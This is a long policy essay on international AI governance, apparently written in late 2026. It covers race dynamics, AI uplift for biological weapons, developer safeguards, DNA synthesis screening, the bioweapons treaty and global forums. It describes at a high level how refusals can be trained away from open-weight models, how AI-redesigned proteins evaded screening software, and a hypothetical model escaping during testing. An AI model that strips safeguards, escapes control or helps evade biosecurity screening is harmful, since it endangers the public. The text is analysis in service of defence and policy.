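People who think the race is unstoppable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Others describe it as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. The games can differ in a single number, as in this invented example:

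| What happens | Payoff to a country in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In a stag hunt, a country will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even with that trust, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to make racing alone unattractive.

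*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that governments face a prisoner's dilemma if they care about their strength relative to a rival, because a country that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from a misaligned system lies in the future. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes as shown in the right-hand column, because a country that races alone still risks catastrophe.

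Much of this disagreement is about how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on surveys of experts, that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Suppose two equal states each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first but risks catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if C is below about 2.3. Above that, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

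This arithmetic is much simpler than Roussel and colleagues' model, which adds unequal rivals and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In one of their four scenarios, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the trailing country races to overtake it. In another, a catastrophe would be so harmful that both pause without needing to trust each other. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but a reader who rejects their 15% can substitute another number.

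A government that thinks the danger is small may not see a dilemma. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safety earn 59 each, and two who never do earn 68 each if no disaster strikes. Both are better off racing unless the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

#### What would show which game it is

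Which game the governments are in depends on what each would do if it were certain that the other had stopped. Public statements are weak evidence of this, because a government in either game gains by saying that it would stop too. Trump's fear of losing the American lead is also consistent with both games. Better evidence would be a government giving up something valuable, for example by holding back a model while it was ahead or by accepting inspections that it could not evade. Internal papers that ranked loss of control above loss of the lead as a danger would also help, but little evidence of either kind is public.

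The diplomatic record is mixed. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at talks in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

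Xi's position is weaker evidence of a stag hunt than it looks, because China has far less computing power than the United States, and a country that is behind gains whenever the leader slows down more. Trump's position looks more like that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, or of a government that simply prefers to race. I suspect that which game the countries are in depends on the risk. Each may want to be the only one with the strongest military AI, but neither gains if a terrorist group gets a model that can break into power grids.

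### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A known danger point can make cooperation easier, because a country that falls short knows it will suffer too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people are unsure where that point is. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten.

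Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 for a common pool. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a computer drew it at random from a range after the students had paid. Before buying, students announced non-binding pledges.

| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
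|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75, less than the chip costs. The buyer breaks even at a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

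Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold made no difference to cooperation. Mengesha applies these experiments to frontier AI but overstates the result by writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Doubts about how bad an AI disaster would be might therefore matter less than doubts about which model could cause one.

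A later experiment with 580 students in Vienna also casts doubt on the main result. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports a similar game in which, when the group's total counted, 60% of groups reached a known threshold and the average chance of reaching an unknown threshold between 100 and 200 was 50%. The difference was not statistically significant. The Vienna students kept their pledges more often than the Magdeburg students and had not played the practice rounds that might have taught the Magdeburg students to distrust each other.

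When every member had to reach the threshold individually, though, uncertainty cut the success rate from 90% to 15%. Only 5% of those students gave nothing, but the others could not make up for them. This version is probably closer to frontier AI, since one careless developer can do great damage. Talking helped, as groups that could not make pledges succeeded only 30% of the time without uncertainty and 2% with it.

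I would not apply the percentages to governments. The students were equals playing for a few euros, and they knew the exact range in which the threshold lay. AI experts disagree about whether there is a single danger point, and countries can watch each other and adjust over years. The reasoning about incentives carries over better. It suggests that the thresholds ministers promised at Seoul but never produced would have given governments a stronger reason to stop short of dangerous capabilities, by identifying which ones they were. But knowing a little more may change nothing, since narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 in Magdeburg did not help any group avoid disaster.

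### Obstacles outside the models

Having so few countries with frontier developers ought to make agreement easier, since a deal between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier training. But with only two main players, each can treat the other's loss as its own gain. Countries without frontier developers share the danger but have little to offer in exchange for more caution.

Governments have less reason to limit AI models that have military value. The skill that let GPT-6.2 Astra break into AISI's hardest test network would also be useful to an intelligence agency. A government that limits such models also limits its own weapons, so its cost in the free-riding example may be far above 10.

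Secrecy makes it hard to reward restraint because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily confirm what the other is training, though verification methods might change this. The White House, already alarmed by suspected Chinese access to Mythos, would hardly accept Beijing's word about a secret training run.

### The case for self-interest

Governments may still act without a treaty. A developer's accident may well hurt its own country first, and terrorists threaten both the United States and China. According to China's account of the September talks, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two distrustful governments can both want an incident channel, since they can set one up without giving up any capability and a misunderstood cyberattack could be disastrous for both. ABC News' *China and the US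 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but some experts still thought such steps could stop problems from escalating.

Governments have also acted alone. The US government began reviewing models before release although China had promised nothing in return, and the EU and California passed binding laws without waiting for other governments. In the free-riding example, they behaved like the country that bears 30% of the loss.

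However, self-interest steers governments towards some safeguards more than others. The American review is sensible, but it mainly protects the organisations that get early access. A hospital in a country without that access is no safer, and may be worse off if attackers turn to easier targets. Governments will readily fund defences that protect their own country. They have much less reason to fund work that makes a model safer for everyone, or to help a careless developer in another country, even where that would prevent more harm.

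## Biological misuse: where national controls leave gaps

Biological weapons show most clearly why carelessness abroad matters. Suppose an attacker in one country gets advice from an AI model built in a second and buys DNA from a company in a third. The police where the attacker lives may know nothing about it. The developer sees some technical questions, and the DNA company sees an order and a delivery address. If the attacker releases a contagious pathogen, travellers can carry it to a fourth country before doctors identify it. That country may have strict laws on AI and DNA sales, but they would not have applied to the attacker, the developer or the DNA company.

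Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

### Five barriers and who controls them

An attacker who wanted AI's help to cause an outbreak would have to get past several barriers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers American defences in roughly the order of this table, from AI models to the response to an outbreak.

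| Barrier | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on general-purpose models | Block dangerous requests | The developer, with some legal duties in the EU and a few US states |
| Control of biological design tools | Limits who can use AI that designs proteins or genomes | Mostly the people who build the tools |
| Gene synthesis screening | Checks orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them | DNA suppliers, under rules that differ by country |
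| Laboratory oversight | Limits who may work with dangerous pathogens, and how | National regulators, research funders and institutions |
| Public health response | Detects an outbreak, treats the sick and develops vaccines | National and local health agencies |

None of these barriers is reliable alone. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a stack can still block most attempts. If three independent barriers each stop 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% get past all three.

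But the weakest-link problem applies here too, and in this case attackers can choose which model and DNA supplier to use. An attacker who finds a model without safeguards and a supplier that doesn't screen faces only the third barrier, and the chance of getting through rises from 0.8% to 20%.

### How much AI helps a novice

The most widely used test of AI's practical knowledge of viruses is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work and leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Human experts got 21.1% of those 107 right.

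That score is better than it looks, because each question lists several statements and an answer must identify all the true ones. A person guessing at random among five statements would be right about 3% of the time. Even so, the best model of early 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

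The VCT tests the model alone, but an attacker would be a person using one, so researchers also run uplift studies. Two of these compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on computers in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

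| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Eight sets of biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Models | Mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Mid-2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

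#### On a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. On four of the question sets, the researchers could compare novices with experts who had used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

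The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were sometimes overruling good answers or failing to ask for them. The result has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions online, and some had experience of testing language models, which most novices would lack. Several of the researchers work at SecureBio, the biosecurity group whose staff developed the VCT. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

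#### At the bench

Hong and colleagues gave participants, mostly undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The participants received only safety training and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

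Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

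Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. A larger effect is unlikely for models of this generation and users of this kind.

The trial was poor at detecting smaller effects, though. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work, but the funders had no authority over its design. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before they began.

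### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

Written tests measure whether someone has the right plan, while laboratory trials also measure whether they can carry it out. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten people with a correct plan has the practical skill to follow it. The success rate then rises from 4% to 8%. With 75 people in each group, the expected result is three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse.

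The participants' accounts support this explanation. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

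Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. The models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and participants using them asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. EconoTimes reports a similar weakness in the models AISI tested, which had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. An expert would catch many of these mistakes, so the same model may help a trained biologist much more than it helps a student.

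Both trials are also old for this field. The laboratory participants mostly used models released before July 2025. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the study ended. Even these two models were about 16 months old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models, because AI, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using both are improving.

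Newer developer tests do not fill the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, still relies on the VCT and a similar test on human pathogens, and it notes that its VCT results cover only the questions without images. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests were one reason it dropped its promise to pause.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can find support in these results. In the only large public trial to put novices in a laboratory, AI did not help more of them finish. Even the high end of the estimate, a 2.62-fold increase, applies to a very small starting number. A real attempt could also fail at its hardest steps, which the trial left out: buying materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding the police and combining the separate tasks into one project.

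Two past cases also give no reason to think that a lack of written instructions held attackers back. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who already had the skill and the material.

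Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, also argues in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that the tests' measurements are far from an estimate of real-world risk. A high VCT score does not measure how many people want to attack. Safeguards built on such scores also have drawbacks, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses blocks people who work on vaccines too.

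This argument is persuasive about novices in 2025 but weaker about people with some training, whom neither trial studied. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. None of them necessarily intended harm, since the same experiment can serve medicine or a weapon. But they were much closer to being able to act on the answers than the undergraduates in Massachusetts.

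The sceptics' case also depends on laboratory work remaining difficult for beginners. Laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, but automated laboratories could do more of the handwork, and Hong's participants with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A reasonable reading is that AI had not made bioweapons easy for beginners by mid-2025, and that nobody has comparably good evidence about the models of late 2026. This uncertainty justifies safeguards that place a light burden on research more readily than those that place a heavy one. Checking DNA orders hinders legitimate researchers far less than a model that refuses to discuss viruses.

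### Developers' safeguards, and what open weights do to them

In 2025, the leading companies decided they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3, partly because its own small trials had shown that the model notably improved participants' plans for acquiring such weapons, as Zhang and colleagues recount. That July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology, and Google reported soon afterwards that a version of Gemini 2.5 had reached an early-warning level.

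Their protections are similar. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A classifier then checks the conversation and can block an answer, and staff can investigate or ban accounts that repeatedly make such requests. Some developers exempt vetted scientists from certain filters.

They differ more in how well these layers work, as AISI's attempts to break them showed. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses. Biology students also need much of that information, so the figure does not show that nine in ten users got past a filter.

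Gounder's claim that there are no legal guardrails behind these choices is slightly too strong, because the EU requires developers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons. But neither law specifies which requests a developer must block, and the review in Trump's June order tests only for hacking ability.

Open weights remove most of this protection. Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a downloaded copy of the model. Further training can remove the model's refusals. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but a user who has the missing papers can supply them.

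Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the safety classifiers switched off, so their results are a fair guide to how much an unprotected model of that generation helps. Open-weight models trail by roughly half a year in hacking. If the lag is similar in biology, anyone can now download a model more capable than those in either trial, and the 1.4-fold estimate would apply to models that no company or government can withdraw.

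### Tools that design biology

Unlike chatbots, which give advice about biology, biological design tools can produce designs for new proteins and genomes. Zakaria and colleagues distinguish these tools by what they do. Protein-shape predictors such as AlphaFold mostly help scientists understand existing biology. Other tools generate new proteins that may work like a known protein without resembling it. Researchers have also used genome-scale models such as Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

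Hardly any rules cover AI tools built for biology. The reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, so they probably don't cover a tool that only designs proteins. Universities develop many of these tools and publish them for other scientists to use.

One technical idea is to watermark proteins designed with AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that does this without spoiling the proteins' function. A DNA supplier could then recognise designs from tools it trusts. An attacker would use a tool that adds no watermark, so suppliers would have to check unmarked orders more closely, and for years these would include most legitimate orders.

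### Checking DNA orders

Someone with a digital design still needs physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from a supplier. Gene synthesis screening begins when the supplier's software compares an order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the work is legitimate, and then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Machines that print DNA on a laboratory bench need the same checks built in, because no supplier sees what they make.

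Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse by introducing nucleic acid screening, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how the main Western jurisdictions have diverged since then.

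| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | National policy, November 2026 | Guidance, October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Nobody | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| Benchtop machines | Must refuse a job that a verified screener has not approved | Included in the guidance | Must have screening built in |
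| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more | None | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| Timing | Fully in force in October 2027 | Already published | Adoption expected in 2027 |

#### The American rule and its missing customers

The Biden administration first tied screening to federal research money in April 2024. Its framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers would at first screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and from October 2026 they would screen those of 50 or more. In May 2025, days after the first stage was due to start, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

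The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is stronger in several ways. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers can no longer just attest that they screen. NIST will set the standards, verify the software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders will be reported directly to the FBI and other authorities. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to take the policy seriously.

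The policy still applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States receives none. An attacker is even less likely to hold a federal grant. The policy is also meant to encourage screening of all orders, but nothing enforces this, and a supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening.

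*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews by *Science* with biosecurity experts, who found other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about buyers who split an order among several suppliers.

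Congress could make DNA synthesis screening compulsory for every provider. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741, 2026) would require the commerce secretary to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Both have Republican and Democratic sponsors. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have little to lose by supporting rules for another industry. The manufacturers would have to pay for the checks, but they also have a reason to want a law, since responsible firms now compete with others that skip the expense.

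Despite this support, neither bill has become law, and both lapse when the new Congress meets in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next session.

#### Suppliers in other countries

Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. That estimate fits a law covering the whole market better than it fits the present policy, which leaves out private buyers.

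The other half is harder to reach. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide that could identify screening at only 69. That figure probably makes the gap look worse than it is, because the biggest suppliers handle a large share of orders and mostly do screen, and some small ones may screen without advertising it. China, for instance, has no national mandate, but its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to an industry group whose members promise to check orders. In interviews across 15 African countries, though, researchers reported little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

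Suppliers that belong to the industry group can miss dangerous orders too. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the group, shipped material, enough in total to reconstruct the genome. Each company saw only its own part of the purchase. A shared system for comparing orders could detect such split purchases, but suppliers would have to tell competitors, some of them in rival countries, what their customers are buying.

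#### When AI disguises a sequence

Screening software traditionally looks for resemblance to known threats. In a study published in Science in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether such software would catch harmful proteins that AI had redesigned to look different but that might still work. The team generated many altered versions, entirely on computers, and ran them through several suppliers' screening software, which missed many of them. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing, and the updated versions caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences.

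The study is a good example of how to handle a dangerous finding, because suppliers had a fix before a description of the problem reached attackers. It did not show that the disguised proteins would have worked, since nobody made them. Zakaria and colleagues report that, in later tests, updated software still varied in how well it recognised redesigned sequences in fragments. Each improvement also widens the gap between suppliers that screen well and those that don't screen, because only suppliers that install an update benefit from it.

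### Laboratories and outbreaks

Gronvall's broader objection to the American policy is that DNA synthesis is only one way to make a dangerous pathogen. Someone who already has a microbe may be able to alter it without ordering anything suspicious, and then only the laboratory could notice.

Laboratory rules are national, and in the United States they too depend heavily on funding. A July 2026 White House policy treats some research as too dangerous to pursue, including research abroad without proper oversight, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It holds scientists, institutions and funders responsible for assessing and reporting risky work. An unregistered laboratory with no grant has nobody to report to. Mehta and Hopkins mention one near Las Vegas that federal agents discovered only recently.

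If every earlier barrier fails, doctors and public health agencies have to contain the outbreak. The World Health Organization can coordinate them but cannot order a government to report a cluster of illness or share a sample, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. That is probably the safest investment on the list, because it would help just as much in a natural pandemic, even if the sceptics are right about AI.

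### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has never had a way to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and civilian power stations do not need weapons-grade uranium. But a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to keep a deadly pathogen and the equipment to grow it. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans holding pathogens for hostile purposes or in quantities that peaceful work does not justify. A government can hide its purpose and quickly change the quantity it holds.

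Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections have some force, but the rejection left members relying on annual declarations, which many do not submit. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

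The members set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In late 2026, the convention still has no inspectors. The next full review conference is due by the end of 2027, where a single government can block a protocol because members decide by consensus. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme, but their findings would still depend on what governments let them see.

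Inspections would do more to constrain governments than a lone attacker. Article IV of the convention addresses individuals by requiring each member to prevent biological weapons activity on its territory through whatever measures its constitution calls for. It does not mention DNA suppliers or AI developers, neither of which existed in anything like their present form in 1972. A member that has never passed a screening law can therefore claim to be complying.

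## The competing international forums

Governments have a treaty on biological weapons, but for frontier AI they have a growing number of forums, most of which produce no binding rules. The United States and China lead rival forums. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found that governance was largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

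| Forum | Members | Main output | Legal force | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | One session so far | None | Part of one of its four themes |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Code of conduct, and company reports that the OECD publishes | Voluntary | Companies describe how they test and manage risks |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Indirect |
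| G20 | Large economies, including the US, China and Russia | Ministerial statement, September 2026 | None | No heading of its own |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, led by China | Founding agreement, July 2026 | No clear commitments yet | Little so far |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Declaration and projects on supply chains | Non-binding | Little; the focus is on chips and minerals |

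### The UN Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy discussion that would use its findings. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments kept military uses off the agenda.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, while the EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). Either way, it was far larger than Bletchley. Participants agreed no rules. The main idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with technical matters, such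 as shared terms and comparable risk categories, and finishing them by 2027.

The dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised a third. Chatham House points out that a new secretary-general could neglect the dialogue, though not abolish it.

#### Safety or access first?

Before Geneva, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

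Capacity-building means helping countries get computing power, skilled staff and officials who understand the technology. A government with no frontier developer in its country has good reason to make this its priority. It can do little about how a company in California tests a model, but with help it could use AI in its hospitals and schools. Many developing countries also fear that others will write the rules without them. At the dialogue's launch, Iraq spoke for the G77, a large group of developing countries, and asked for meaningful steps to close gaps in infrastructure and skills.

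A government can rank safety second and still want it badly, so the ranking does not show that governments care little about safety. The other groups' answers may also overstate public concern, since people who write to the UN about AI governance are probably more worried about it than most. Building capacity and improving safety also overlap. Kenya's membership of the testing network does both, and so would helping African countries that have no rules on screening DNA orders.

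In Geneva, the EU instead asked for a "credible, independent scientific baseline" that would help prevent a race to the bottom. This suits the EU, which already has a detailed law and would like others to accept the evidence behind it. The request also exposed a disagreement about who should supply the evidence. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, according to CSIS, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the panel.

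### Company reports and a European treaty

The G7's Hiroshima process is aimed most directly at frontier developers. It produced a code of conduct for them in October 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test their systems and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The shared questions make it easier to compare companies than the separate safety frameworks they promised in Seoul do, but companies can decline to take part.

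G7 officials updated the framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of digital ministers in Paris. The new version draws on more data sources, and officials are encouraging wider use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. The ministers adopted a declaration on 29 May that included secure AI among its four priorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026).

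Two weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Évian and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others. They discussed sharing information about incidents, but none of their published texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The omission is a bad sign for the process, which is voluntary and depends on companies thinking that governments care whether they take part.

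The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI in general. Its convention requires members to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include every G7 country, Israel and Ukraine.

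The convention binds a signatory only once that signatory has ratified it and it has entered into force. By that summer only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

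Even then, it would do little about frontier risk. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model that escapes during an internal test, and the EU's AI Act might not cover such a model either.

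Members can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option in a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Such alternative measures must still serve the treaty's purpose, but two members could treat the same developer quite differently.

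### The G20 and national sovereignty

The Trump administration objects to all this on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration thinks international bodies tend to produce burdensome rules and give China influence. It would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to build on American technology.

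A year later, Kratsios' office and the Commerce Department hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In a statement on 2 September 2026, the ministers asked each government to make its own policy on new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing them, though they left room for international discussion. MeriTalk lists the statement's six subjects as innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce development, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. A companion text, the AI Prosperity Objectives, is about growth and adoption.

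All G20 members, including China and Russia, signed the text, although they still disagree about oversight and safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Like the Bletchley Declaration, the text suits governments with detailed AI laws as well as those with none.

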